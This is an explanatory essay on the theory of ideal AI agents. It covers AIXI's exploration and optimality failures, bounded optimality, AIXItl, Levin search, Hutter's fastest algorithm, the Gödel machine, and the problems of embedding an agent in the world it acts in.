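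Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the machine, but it can't rank agents either, because every policy is Pareto optimal. If an agent always plays L, any rival that does better in some world must at some point first play something else. Leike and Hutter construct a world that gives both agents the same percepts up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that plays L there and 0 forever to one that doesn't. The rival does worse in this world, so it doesn't do at least as well in every world. The same construction works for any other policy, even an uncomputable one, because the world's program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

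### Does AIXI at least learn in the long run?

A bad start might not matter if the agent eventually learned to act well. An agent's shortfall is the difference between the reward it can expect from its present position and the most that any policy could expect from there. Researchers call an agent asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if its shortfall vanishes over time in every one of them. The strong version of this standard requires the shortfall itself to go to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over the agent's life so far go to zero, which lets the agent keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare.

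AIXI fails even the weak version. Orseau proved this in 2010, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, for every agent that plans from a fixed prior over all computable environments, so choosing a better universal machine would not help. The key to the proof, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

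The agent may have good reasons to stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an example in which one action always earns a reward of 0.5. A second action earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it earns 0 for ever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never earning a reward, and 1/4 to it earning 1 from the start. Each reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore.

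Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the action will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103. Another try at any later step is worth at most about 0.455, less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts to give rewards at step 150, the agent will miss half of the available reward from then on. It still made no error of reasoning, because there was a 102 in 103 chance that the action would never give a reward.

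Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic agent, meaning one that never acts at random, can meet the strong version of the standard. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. To meet the standard in this world, an agent must eventually give up long runs of "down". In a second world, which looks the same until after that point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so it stays at 0.5 when it could have had at least 0.75. They proved this for every discount function that a program can compute.

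No deterministic program can meet even the weak version, for the same kind of reason that AIXI is uncomputable. For some agents whose planning horizon grows in proportion to their age, no deterministic policy can meet it, computable or not, because each test they would need takes up a fixed share of their life.

### Agents that keep exploring

Several agents avoid AIXI's failure by exploring more than they would if they only maximized expected reward. In Thompson sampling, the simplest to describe, the agent picks a world at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were the real one, and then picks again. The true world never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps acting on it from time to time. When the agent acts on a false world in which it expects more reward, it learns that the expectation was wrong. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically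 Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever prior it starts with.

In the example with L and R, the agent would pick one of the more favourable worlds about one time in ten. If R is the best action in those worlds, the agent has a 99.5 per cent chance of trying it within 50 picks. It then discovers that R gives a reward of 1, and the dogmatic prior no longer determines its behaviour.

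Other designs seek out information directly. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more. The table shows which standards these agents meet across all computable environments, while AIXI meets none of them.

| Standard | What must go to zero | Agents that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall, with probability 1 | Inq, if it looks only a limited distance ahead |
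| In mean | The expected shortfall | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | The average shortfall so far, with probability 1 | BayesExp, if its horizon grows slowly enough |

Inq can meet the strong standard because it acts partly at random, and Lattimore and Hutter's proof doesn't account for agents that do. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) leaves open whether a far-sighted agent could also meet that standard. These agents don't have to be harder to compute than AIXI. Leike constructed a limit-computable version of BayesExp that still meets the weak standard.

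### The price of exploration

If the punishing world in the example is the real one, AIXI collects 0.5 at every step. The Thompson sampler will almost certainly try R within 50 picks and get nothing from then on. AIXI's caution protects it here but would be a mistake in the other world, and the agent can't learn which world it is in by playing L.

A trap is a situation that an agent can enter but not leave. Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because it measures the agent's shortfall only against what is still achievable. If every action in a trap gives 0 reward, every action is optimal, so the trapped agent meets the standard perfectly. Leike and colleagues therefore advise some skepticism about the standard. They add that an agent must even explore traps to meet it, in case they contain high rewards.

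Cohen and colleagues made this precise. Suppose an agent has tried something a thousand times without benefit. Some computable world is consistent with everything the agent has seen, but grants the maximum reward forever after the next try. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable world can't ignore this one, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after any number of tries. If each try carries even a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 per cent, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

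Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that meets the strong standard will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to reach any situation in which it could be destroyed. A slightly weaker result holds for the weak standard. The proofs assume that the true world offers no way to secure near-maximum reward forever, but Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq end up the same way even without that assumption. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation rather than safety, because an agent with any real freedom of action in our world could find a way to harm itself.

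Too much exploration can also reduce an agent's reward where nothing is dangerous. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the first pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. If there are 1,000 others and the first pays 0.99, an agent that plans as AIXI does stays with the first machine and forfeits 10 over 1,000 rounds, while a Thompson sampler searches for the machine that pays 1 and forfeits about 500.

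Mistakes are easier to recover from in some worlds than in others. Leike and colleagues proved that a Thompson sampler's average loss per step goes to zero, even compared with an agent that knew the world from the start, if the reward lost in recovering from mistakes becomes small enough over time and the agent's discounting is well behaved. The assumption about recovery suits a game that the agent can replay, but not a world in which it can die.

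Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves the risks of exploring to a mentor. It hands over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise takes the action it calculates to be best. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In a simple simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the exploring agents. But if the mentor is human, their theorem guarantees only human-level performance.

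### Replies in AIXI's defence

One reply is that AIXI's behavior is rational even when it turns out badly. Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), calls it "still the most rational one". Cohen and colleagues likewise find it reasonable to stop exploring when it is no longer worth the risk. Even a superintelligence would presumably not try every dangerous action. This answers the objection that AIXI doesn't learn everything, but it doesn't help the dogmatic AIXI, which reasons flawlessly from absurd starting beliefs. The online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* applies the same point to caution in general. How much such an agent explores depends on its prior, so nothing ensures that it balances exploration and safety well.

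Another reply is that changing the machine has a limited effect, because any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator of fixed length. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, the bound on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor rises by about 350, however long the sequence. The predictor therefore still works in the long run, but the bound guarantees little to someone who needs only 200 predictions.

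Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no counterpart to the theorem that protects prediction from a bad choice of machine. In the example with L and R, translating from the ordinary machine to the dogmatic one takes only three or four extra bits at the start of a program, yet the agent loses 0.5 reward at every step forever. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent that avoids R never sees the reward for R.

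Perhaps we should rule out contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, and an ordinary programming language probably wouldn't give most of its weight to a world that punishes any departure from L. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the ranking he wanted does not exist.

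Requiring short translators to and from some trusted machine would exclude some bad machines but not all, and someone would still have to choose the trusted machine. The requirement would exclude the machine that scrambles actions, which needs a translator about as long as the agent's lifetime. But a dogmatic machine for a simple rule such as "always play L" could pass, because the rule takes few bits to describe. The appeal to natural machines makes good behavior plausible without proving it, and Orseau's result still holds.

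Data may help more, and Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much of it as possible from interesting sources. In the example, a billion more records of L giving a reward of 0.5 would change nothing, since all the worlds predict them. But a reliable record of this agent taking R and receiving a reward of 1 would immediately rule out the punishing world.

Records of other agents help less, because they fit perfectly with a world in which R rewards everyone except this agent. The program for that world is longer, so an ordinary machine would give it less weight, but a contrived one need not. Genewein and colleagues mention in another context that watching others is not always enough to learn to make decisions. A large library of human experience would still correct most of the odd beliefs that a reasonable choice of machine might give AIXI. The library would prevent failures wherever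 its records bear on the choices AIXI faces, and how many choices that covers depends on the library.

Leike and Hutter note that the problem also disappears if the agent considers only worlds with limited memory and no traps, and looks further ahead as it ages. The self-optimising theorem covers this class of worlds, and a prior over them can't include eternal punishment. But such an agent no longer covers every computable environment, which was the reason for calling AIXI universal.

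### AIXI against a human in our world

AIXI is still optimal on average under its own prior. A person's behavior is also a policy, so AIXI's average reward is at least as high as any person's, given the same actions, observations and rewards. This implies very little about any one world. If the shortest program for our world were only 100 bits long, the prior would give our world a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. AIXI could fail completely in our world and make up for it with an immeasurably small advantage in other worlds.

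Experience can tighten the comparison. Suppose AIXI has seen enough data to give a combined probability of 0.99 to worlds where its own plan and the person's plan would each turn out as well as they would in ours. On a scale from 0 to 1, AIXI can then do at most about 0.01 worse than the person in our world, because gains in the remaining worlds, which have a combined probability of only 0.01, could not make up for a larger gap. If the probability is only 0.1, as it is for the hopeful worlds in the example with L and R, the same calculation guarantees nothing.

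The claim that AIXI would match people in our world requires that its machine and its data together determine the results of the actions that matter, including actions it has never taken. This is plausible for an ordinary machine and a vast library, but it doesn't follow from AIXI's definition. It would also show only that AIXI does about as well as people or better. A superintelligence would have to do far better at nearly all cognitive tasks, and whether AIXI would also depends on how much room for improvement people have left.

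## Is there a best agent that a finite computer can run?

No program computes AIXI, so no computer can run it. A more modest ideal is the best agent that a particular computer can run. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines an agent as bounded-optimal if its program has the highest expected value of all the programs its machine can run. Such an agent always exists. The proof takes only a few lines, but it doesn't show how good the agent is or how to find it.

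### Programs, actions and computations

The definition needs a machine M, a set of environments **E** with a probability for each, and a utility function that gives a number to every way things can turn out. V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility when M runs program l. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that M can run.

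Perfect rationality is a different standard, under which an agent takes the best action at every instant, given what it has observed, and its thinking takes no time. A chess program on a personal computer could search every line of play to the end and so find the best move, but in a tournament it would lose on time long before it finished. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational, because it eventually finds what would have been the right move. They suggest it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

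An agent could try to fix this by choosing its calculations as carefully as its actions, but making that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. For each decision, the agent would work out which calculations lead to the best result after accounting for the resources that thinking uses. I. J. Good proposed a version of this approach in 1971. A chess player who spends ten minutes deciding which moves to examine has ten minutes less to examine them.

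Bounded optimality avoids this problem because it ranks whole programs, and a program's score already reflects any time it spends deciding what to think about. The best program doesn't have to reason about its own reasoning, and it will consist of quick reflexes if those score highest.

### Why a best program exists

A computer with finite memory can run only finitely many different programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits. There are at most 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs that fit in that memory, a number with about 20 million digits. Each program has some expected score under tournament conditions, and since there are finitely many scores, at least one program has the highest expected score.

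The argument depends on the machine having limited memory and time. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 − 1/n to a program that prints the whole number n. Without those limits, there is no best program, because another program can always print a larger number. On a finite machine with a deadline, there is a largest number that any program can print, and a program that prints it is the best.

It is easy to prove that a best program exists in this sense, because the proof uses no facts about chess or intelligence. The proof also works for a machine with one bit of program memory, which can hold either of two programs. The better one is bounded-optimal even if it loses every game. To conclude that superintelligence is possible, someone would also have to show that the highest score on some machine is far above human level.

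The argument doesn't help anyone find the program either. Testing every program is hopeless even with 40 bytes of memory, which can hold any of about 2 × 10⁹⁶ programs, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for their 8-megabyte machine. They call a behavior feasible if some program on the machine produces it in time, but to build a superintelligence, people would also have to be able to find that program.

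### A machine whose best program is known

Russell and Subramanian did find the best program for a much simpler machine, a simulated mail sorter. The sorter reads the postcode on a letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. It has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the sorter uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

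For example, suppose one network takes 1 second and reads half of all postcodes correctly, while another takes 5 seconds and reads 90 per cent correctly. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The fast network alone sorts 45 per cent of letters correctly, because it finishes in time nine times out of ten. The slow one also sorts 45 per cent correctly, because it finishes in time only half the time. Running the fast one and then the slow one gives

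$$0.5\times 0.5+0.4\times 0.9=0.61$$

Half the time, only the fast network has finished when the next letter arrives, and 40 per cent of the time both have. No other list does better, so this list is the bounded-optimal program.

Russell and Subramanian used 40 networks in their simulation. There is always a best list that runs from the least accurate network to the most accurate, so only lists in that order need to be considered, but there are still about a trillion of them. Their method builds long lists from the best shorter ones and needs at most about 1.3 million comparisons. At the sorter's most productive speed, about six letters a minute, the best list did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

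This optimum covers only lists of ready-made networks with known speeds and accuracies, so a programmer who could write any code for the same chip might do better. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when the choice of programs is wider, so they also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if there is a fixed number k such that the program, on a machine k times as fast, does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine. In the version they mainly use, this must hold for the worst case among environments at each level of complexity above some threshold.

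For example, a program that faces an unknown deadline can run the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, the first four programs take at most 15 seconds together, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. By the deadline, the faster machine has an answer at least as good as the best 5-second program would give. The same calculation works for any deadline, so k is 4.

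To make up for not knowing the deadline, a program needs a machine only four times as fast. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such programs "unless k were enormous", where k is the required speedup. For the general-purpose methods that Hutter, Levin and Schmidhuber designed, the corresponding extra computation is enormous.

### How AIXItl works

AIXItl is a computable substitute for AIXI. In each cycle, it runs many programs of at most l bits for at most t steps each and takes the action chosen by the program with the highest proven estimate of its own reward.

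Hutter first considered a simpler design that keeps AIXI's formula but includes only environments with short, fast programs. He was dissatisfied because the design is guaranteed to outperform only agents that plan by brute force. A chess player that searches every line of play in a reasonable time plays very poorly, so a guarantee of beating such players means little.

The candidates in AIXItl are therefore whole agents, which may choose actions by any method. In each cycle, a candidate outputs an action and a number, its claimed reward. This number should not exceed the reward the candidate can expect under the Solomonoff prior if it stays in control. A bad program could output a huge number, so AIXItl considers only programs with a proof that they never overstate their expected reward, whatever has happened so far.

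Such proofs can exist even though expected reward under the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. Suppose a program simulates a few possible environments and finds that its plan earns rewards in them. Multiplying each reward by its environment's weight and adding the results gives a guaranteed minimum for the plan's expected reward, because rewards are never negative, so the environments the program hasn't examined can't lower the total.

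The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Go through every string of a chosen length, $l_P$ bits, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates its value.
2. Keep the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for up to t steps. If a program doesn't finish in time, set its claimed reward to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claimed reward, receive the next percept, and go back to step 3.

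The table shows four imaginary programs, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Program | Claimed reward | True expected reward | Is there a short enough proof that it never overstates its value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | Yes |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | No, since it does overstate its value |

AIXItl follows A. It correctly rejects D, but it also rejects C, which would earn the most. It doesn't choose B because B's claimed value is far below its true value.

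Hutter's theorem applies to every program p that is at most l bits long, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that it never overstates its value. After every possible history, AIXItl's claimed reward is at least as high as p's. In this sense, Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p.

The theorem compares the rewards that programs claim, and B shows that the highest claim need not bring the highest reward. AIXItl may not even collect the reward that the winning program claims, because that program can lower its claim in the next cycle, even to 0, which never overstates the reward. Another program may then take over partway through a plan that it can't carry out. Hutter compares this to continuing someone else's game of chess.

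Leaving out programs like C may matter more. Hutter doubts that, above a certain complexity, a program could produce good actions without some kind of justification for them. But he grants that the program may be unable to turn this justification into a provable estimate in a reasonable time. For example, a strong chess player can usually give reasons for a move, but they don't amount to a proof about expected reward.

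Hutter sums up the theorem by saying that if a computable solution to some or all AI problems exists, AIXItl is such a solution. This condition limits what AIXItl can add to an existence proof of superintelligence. If no program within the limits is superintelligent, the theorem gives no reason to expect AIXItl to be. If one is, that program already shows that superintelligence is possible, and AIXItl adds only a very slow way of using it, provided that the program's claims are high and provable.

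A computable agent doesn't need a time limit or a maximum program length. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) presents a family of agents, called UCAI, that avoid both by describing environments in languages whose programs always finish. "More powerful" here means that they cover more environments, not that they choose actions faster.

### What AIXItl costs

AIXItl's computing time per cycle grows in proportion to t × 2ˡ. If l is 100, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. If each runs for a million steps, one action takes 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 billion years, almost three times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is only enough for about 12 letters of text, and every further bit doubles the time.

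The proof requirement may eliminate most of these programs, but checking the proofs takes even longer. A proof about a program has to specify the program, so $l_P$ is normally much larger than l. With proofs of 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings, and each takes around a million steps to check. The same machine would need more than 10²⁸¹ years to do this before its first action, although it would have to do it only once.

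Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, counts AIXItl among "extraordinarily intelligent though physically infeasible agents". AIXItl could run on a real computer if its limits on computation time and program length were very low, and Hutter thought a direct implementation might work for toy problems at best. But such low limits exclude any program that could make AIXItl extraordinarily intelligent.

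### Levin search

The idea of trying all programs at once is older than AIXItl. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin pointed out that an algorithm is not a practical solution to a problem if it requires a "fantastically large amount of work". The method now known as Levin search applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding a text with a given hash fingerprint is one such problem, because anyone can quickly compute the fingerprint of a proposed text.

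Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each n-bit program a share of 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time, and checks every answer. If some n-bit program finds the answer, and running it and checking the answer takes time T, Levin search needs at most 2ⁿ × T, even if nobody knows which program that is. The factor 2ⁿ stays the same however large the problem gets. Complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors, so by their standards this is close to the best possible method. But if a 100-bit program found the answer and the run and check took one second, the bound would be about 4 × 10²² years.

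Hutter (2002) notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that researchers have nevertheless solved some difficult machine-learning problems through careful use of Levin search. But Levin search doesn't work for an agent that has to maximize reward over its lifetime. Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *Gödel Machines* that testing a policy properly would take the agent's whole life, so the agent could test only one.

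### The fastest algorithm for well-defined problems

Hutter's fastest algorithm avoids Levin search's large factor and doesn't need answers that are easy to check. It does require an exactly specified problem, such as multiplying two square tables of numbers. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the algorithm's main idea as searching through all proofs instead of all programs.

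Three processes run at the same time. The first uses 10 per cent of the computing time to search all proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a stated time limit. The second uses another 10 per cent to calculate these limits for the current input. The third uses the remaining 80 per cent to run whichever program has the lowest limit so far. If that program doesn't finish in the time allowed, the third process starts again with twice as much time and the best program then available.

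For every program p that provably solves the problem, including programs nobody has thought of, the algorithm's total time on input x satisfies

$$\text{time}(x)\;\le\;5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot\text{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

Here $t_p(x)$ is a proven limit on p's running time, and $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate that limit. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on p but not on the input x.

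The usual method of multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes time proportional to n³. Suppose an undiscovered method takes time proportional to only n² log n, and a proof of this exists. Hutter's algorithm would then take at most about five times as long as the undiscovered method on large enough tables.

The factor of 5 is a good guide only for extremely long calculations, because the constant $c_p$ roughly doubles with every bit in the proof about p. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound on $c_p$ is around 10³⁰⁹ steps, and the calculation would have to take even longer than that. He calls the bounds "tremendous" and warns that the standard notation can be misleading, because it treats 10⁴² as just another constant. He also suggested using this algorithm to remove the factor of 2ˡ from AIXItl, but the start-up time would then be even longer.

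The restriction to provable programs is essential. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter's algorithm avoids this problem because it is compared only with programs that have proofs. Hutter adds that the algorithm doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. "Do far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" is one of these, so even unlimited time would not be enough until someone specified it exactly.

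### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber objected that AIXItl and Hutter's fastest algorithm use fixed proof searches, so they can never get rid of their own slowdowns, which he said are typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. His alternative, the Gödel machine, can rewrite all of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms describing its hardware, initial software, goal and whatever is known about the environment. While the program acts, the proof searcher looks for a proof that making a particular change to the software now would bring higher expected utility than leaving it as it is. Once it finds one, the machine makes the change.

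Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every such change is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. Leaving the software as it is includes the option of making a better change later, so a proof that changing it now is better than leaving it also proves that a better change isn't worth waiting for.

Some of these proofs may be easy. Suppose the machine starts out running AIXItl in an environment that gives a reward whenever it presses a lever. The machine would spend longer than the age of the universe in AIXItl's set-up phase, earning nothing. With suitable axioms, a short proof would show that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever.

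The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any change worth making. Some true statements have no proof, and a real machine may run out of time before it finds the proofs that do exist. In either case, the machine keeps its original program, however poor that is. The initial proof search is a form of Levin search, so if the shortest useful method of generating proofs takes 100 bits to write down, the search could take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that method alone. The machine can speed up its search only after it finds a first useful change.

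Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But people often adopt improvements without proof because they work well in tests. His own earlier self-modifying programs kept changes that had made rewards come faster and undid the others. A Gödel machine can also learn from such results, but it needs axioms strong enough to turn them into a proof about expected utility.

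### Which of these are bounded-optimal?

AIXI is not bounded-optimal, because no program computes it. Leike and Hutter's limit-computable version isn't bounded-optimal either, because its guesses settle on a good action only eventually, and a real agent has to act in time. AIXI's actions over a finite lifetime could be listed in a finite table, but a computer could store that table only if the lifetime were very short. With two possible percepts per cycle, a table for 100 cycles needs about 10³⁰ entries.

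Of the programs that do run on finite machines, only the mail sorter's best list is provably bounded-optimal.

| Program | What it provably matches or beats | What this costs | Bounded-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail sorter's best list | Every other list of the same networks | Nothing extra | Yes, among such lists |
| Program for unknown deadlines | The best program for each deadline | A machine 4 times as fast | Asymptotically |
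| AIXItl | The claims of programs within its limits that have short enough proofs | About 2ˡ times as much time per cycle, plus set-up | Not proved |
| Levin search | Any n-bit program, if answers are easy to check | A factor of up to 2ⁿ | Not proved |
| Hutter's fastest algorithm | Any program with a proof of correctness and a proven time limit | A factor of 5, plus an enormous start-up cost | Not proved |
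| Gödel machine | Waiting for a different change to its software | A proof search that may never succeed | Not proved |

The theorem compares AIXItl only with programs that are allowed less computing time than AIXItl uses. A machine fast enough to run AIXItl could instead give all of that time to a single program, and the theorem doesn't show that AIXItl would be at least as intelligent as that program. Hutter would have preferred an agent that is at least as intelligent as every rival with the same time limit, but he conceded that one may not exist.

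Hutter's concession is compatible with the proof that a bounded-optimal program always exists. He wanted an agent that does at least as well as every rival after every possible history, while Russell and Subramanian rank programs by a single average score. One chess program may be stronger in the opening and another in the endgame, and the computer may not have enough memory to combine them. Then neither program is at least as good as the other in every position, but some program still has the highest average score.

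## Could an ideal agent be part of the world it acts in?

AIXI's definition puts the agent outside its environment. The agent sends out actions and receives percepts, but nothing in the environment can change how the agent chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't live inside the game. Bounded optimality limits the agent's time and memory but still puts it outside its environment.

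Any agent in our universe is an embedded agent, which means that it is made of the same stuff as its surroundings and that other things can damage or change it. Genewein and colleagues call universal AI "theoretically well understood", but most of that theory describes an agent outside the world. Anyone who offers AIXI as proof that a superintelligence could exist in our universe must also show that something like AIXI could exist inside the world it acts in.

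### What AIXI cannot represent

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI's actions, so a world that contains an AIXI is not one of its hypotheses. A theorem guarantees that AIXI's predictions become accurate, but only if the true world is one of its hypotheses. Its predictions might still become accurate in other worlds.

A lone AIXI outside its environment avoids this problem, because everything except the agent may still be computable. It arises when the environment contains another AIXI. Suppose two of them play matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Each needs to predict the other, but neither has a hypothesis that describes its opponent exactly.

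The anvil problem concerns damage to the agent's own hardware. It is named for the image of an AIXI that drops an anvil on its own head because it doesn't know that its head does the thinking. AIXI can represent some disasters, such as a world that gives no more percepts or rewards after a certain action. It can also learn that a robot arm no longer obeys it. But it can't represent a change in how it chooses, because its formula assumes that it will take the best action at every later step.

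For example, suppose a robot controlled by AIXI earns a reward of 0.5 per step in a workshop. In the furnace room next door, pressing a switch earns 1 per step and doing nothing earns 0. The heat there makes the robot's processor output "do nothing" whatever AIXI's formula recommends. AIXI expects to press the switch, so it values the room at 1 per step and goes in. It then does nothing and earns 0. This matches what it would have predicted for doing nothing, so if someone rescues and repairs the robot, AIXI will still expect to press the switch and will go back in.

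Orseau and Ring (2012) warn in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent with this blind spot "may tend toward highly risky behaviors". They add that the same blind spot means AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot predict, even in principle, that people will improve them with new sensors or more efficient code.

### The best program when the universe runs it

Orseau and Ring remove the separation in two steps. They first let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, while a separate computer still runs the code. They then remove the separate computer, so that the environment itself computes the agent. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value:

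$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi_1$ is the starting program, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits.
- $\pi_t$ is what the agent has become by step $t$, $\pi_{<t}$ is its history before that step, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is its history up to and including it. $\Pi$ is the set of everything it could become.
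- $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the universe turns an agent with this history into $\pi_t$.
- $u$ gives each history a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ says how much step $t$ counts.

The formula has no separate term for actions, because the agent's actions are part of what the universe does next. It also needs no time limit, since the universe determines how fast the agent runs. The length limit applies only to the starting program, which may grow later.

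Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. The agent starts as a small square of cells that includes a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 at every step where the heart survives and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart.

Suppose one starting program leaves the heart where it is, with a 10 per cent risk of destruction at each step. Another moves it behind a barrier, with a 50 per cent risk at the first step but only 1 per cent at each later step. Over a long period in which all steps count equally, the heart survives for about 9 steps on average under the first program and about 50 under the second. The second program therefore scores higher under the formula, even if nothing in it refers to a heart.

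As with bounded optimality, a best program always exists but need not be intelligent. If the length limit is very low, the best program may be an inert pattern that happens to last. Calculating the highest value may be impossible, but the best program is still finite and the universe can run it. This makes the formula more relevant than AIXI to what could exist in our universe.

The formula also requires us to know ρ, which describes the universe. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the framework offers no way to compute ρ, since it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. No agent can be best for every ρ, because an environment that can read an agent's code could give that agent no reward and every other agent the maximum.

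The agent's boundary is also unclear. After the first step, its parts may drift apart or merge with their surroundings, and the utility function may have to depend on the whole universe. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

Orseau and Ring avoid the problem of an agent that reasons about itself by ranking programs from outside, without specifying how the best one reasons. Anyone trying to design such a program still faces the problem. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that rewrite themselves. In one model based on formal logic, a naive agent can put off an important task forever, with each version leaving it to the next.

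### Agents that can predict one another

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who learn by Bayes' rule come to predict one another if each gives positive probability to what the others will actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that set.

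Adding the missing strategies one at a time doesn't work. Suppose player 2's hypotheses don't include player 1's best strategy. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs and may change player 2's best strategy. Player 1's hypotheses may not include that new strategy, and adding it may change player 1's best strategy in turn.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, end this regress. Unlike an ordinary halting oracle, a reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that use the oracle itself, such as "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?"

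This would lead to a paradox if the oracle's answers were always fixed. A machine could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers with a fair coin flip. The machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and at that threshold the oracle's rules allow either answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as randomizing wherever the oracle would otherwise run into a paradox.

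An agent can use the oracle to estimate a probability by repeated halving. It asks whether the probability is above one half, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. With ten questions, the agent can estimate the probability to within about one part in a thousand without running the other agent's program.

A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle considers all machines that can use the same oracle. Leike showed that the agent is itself such a machine. Its prior therefore gives nonzero probability to the true environment (a "grain of truth"), even when that environment contains other equally powerful agents.

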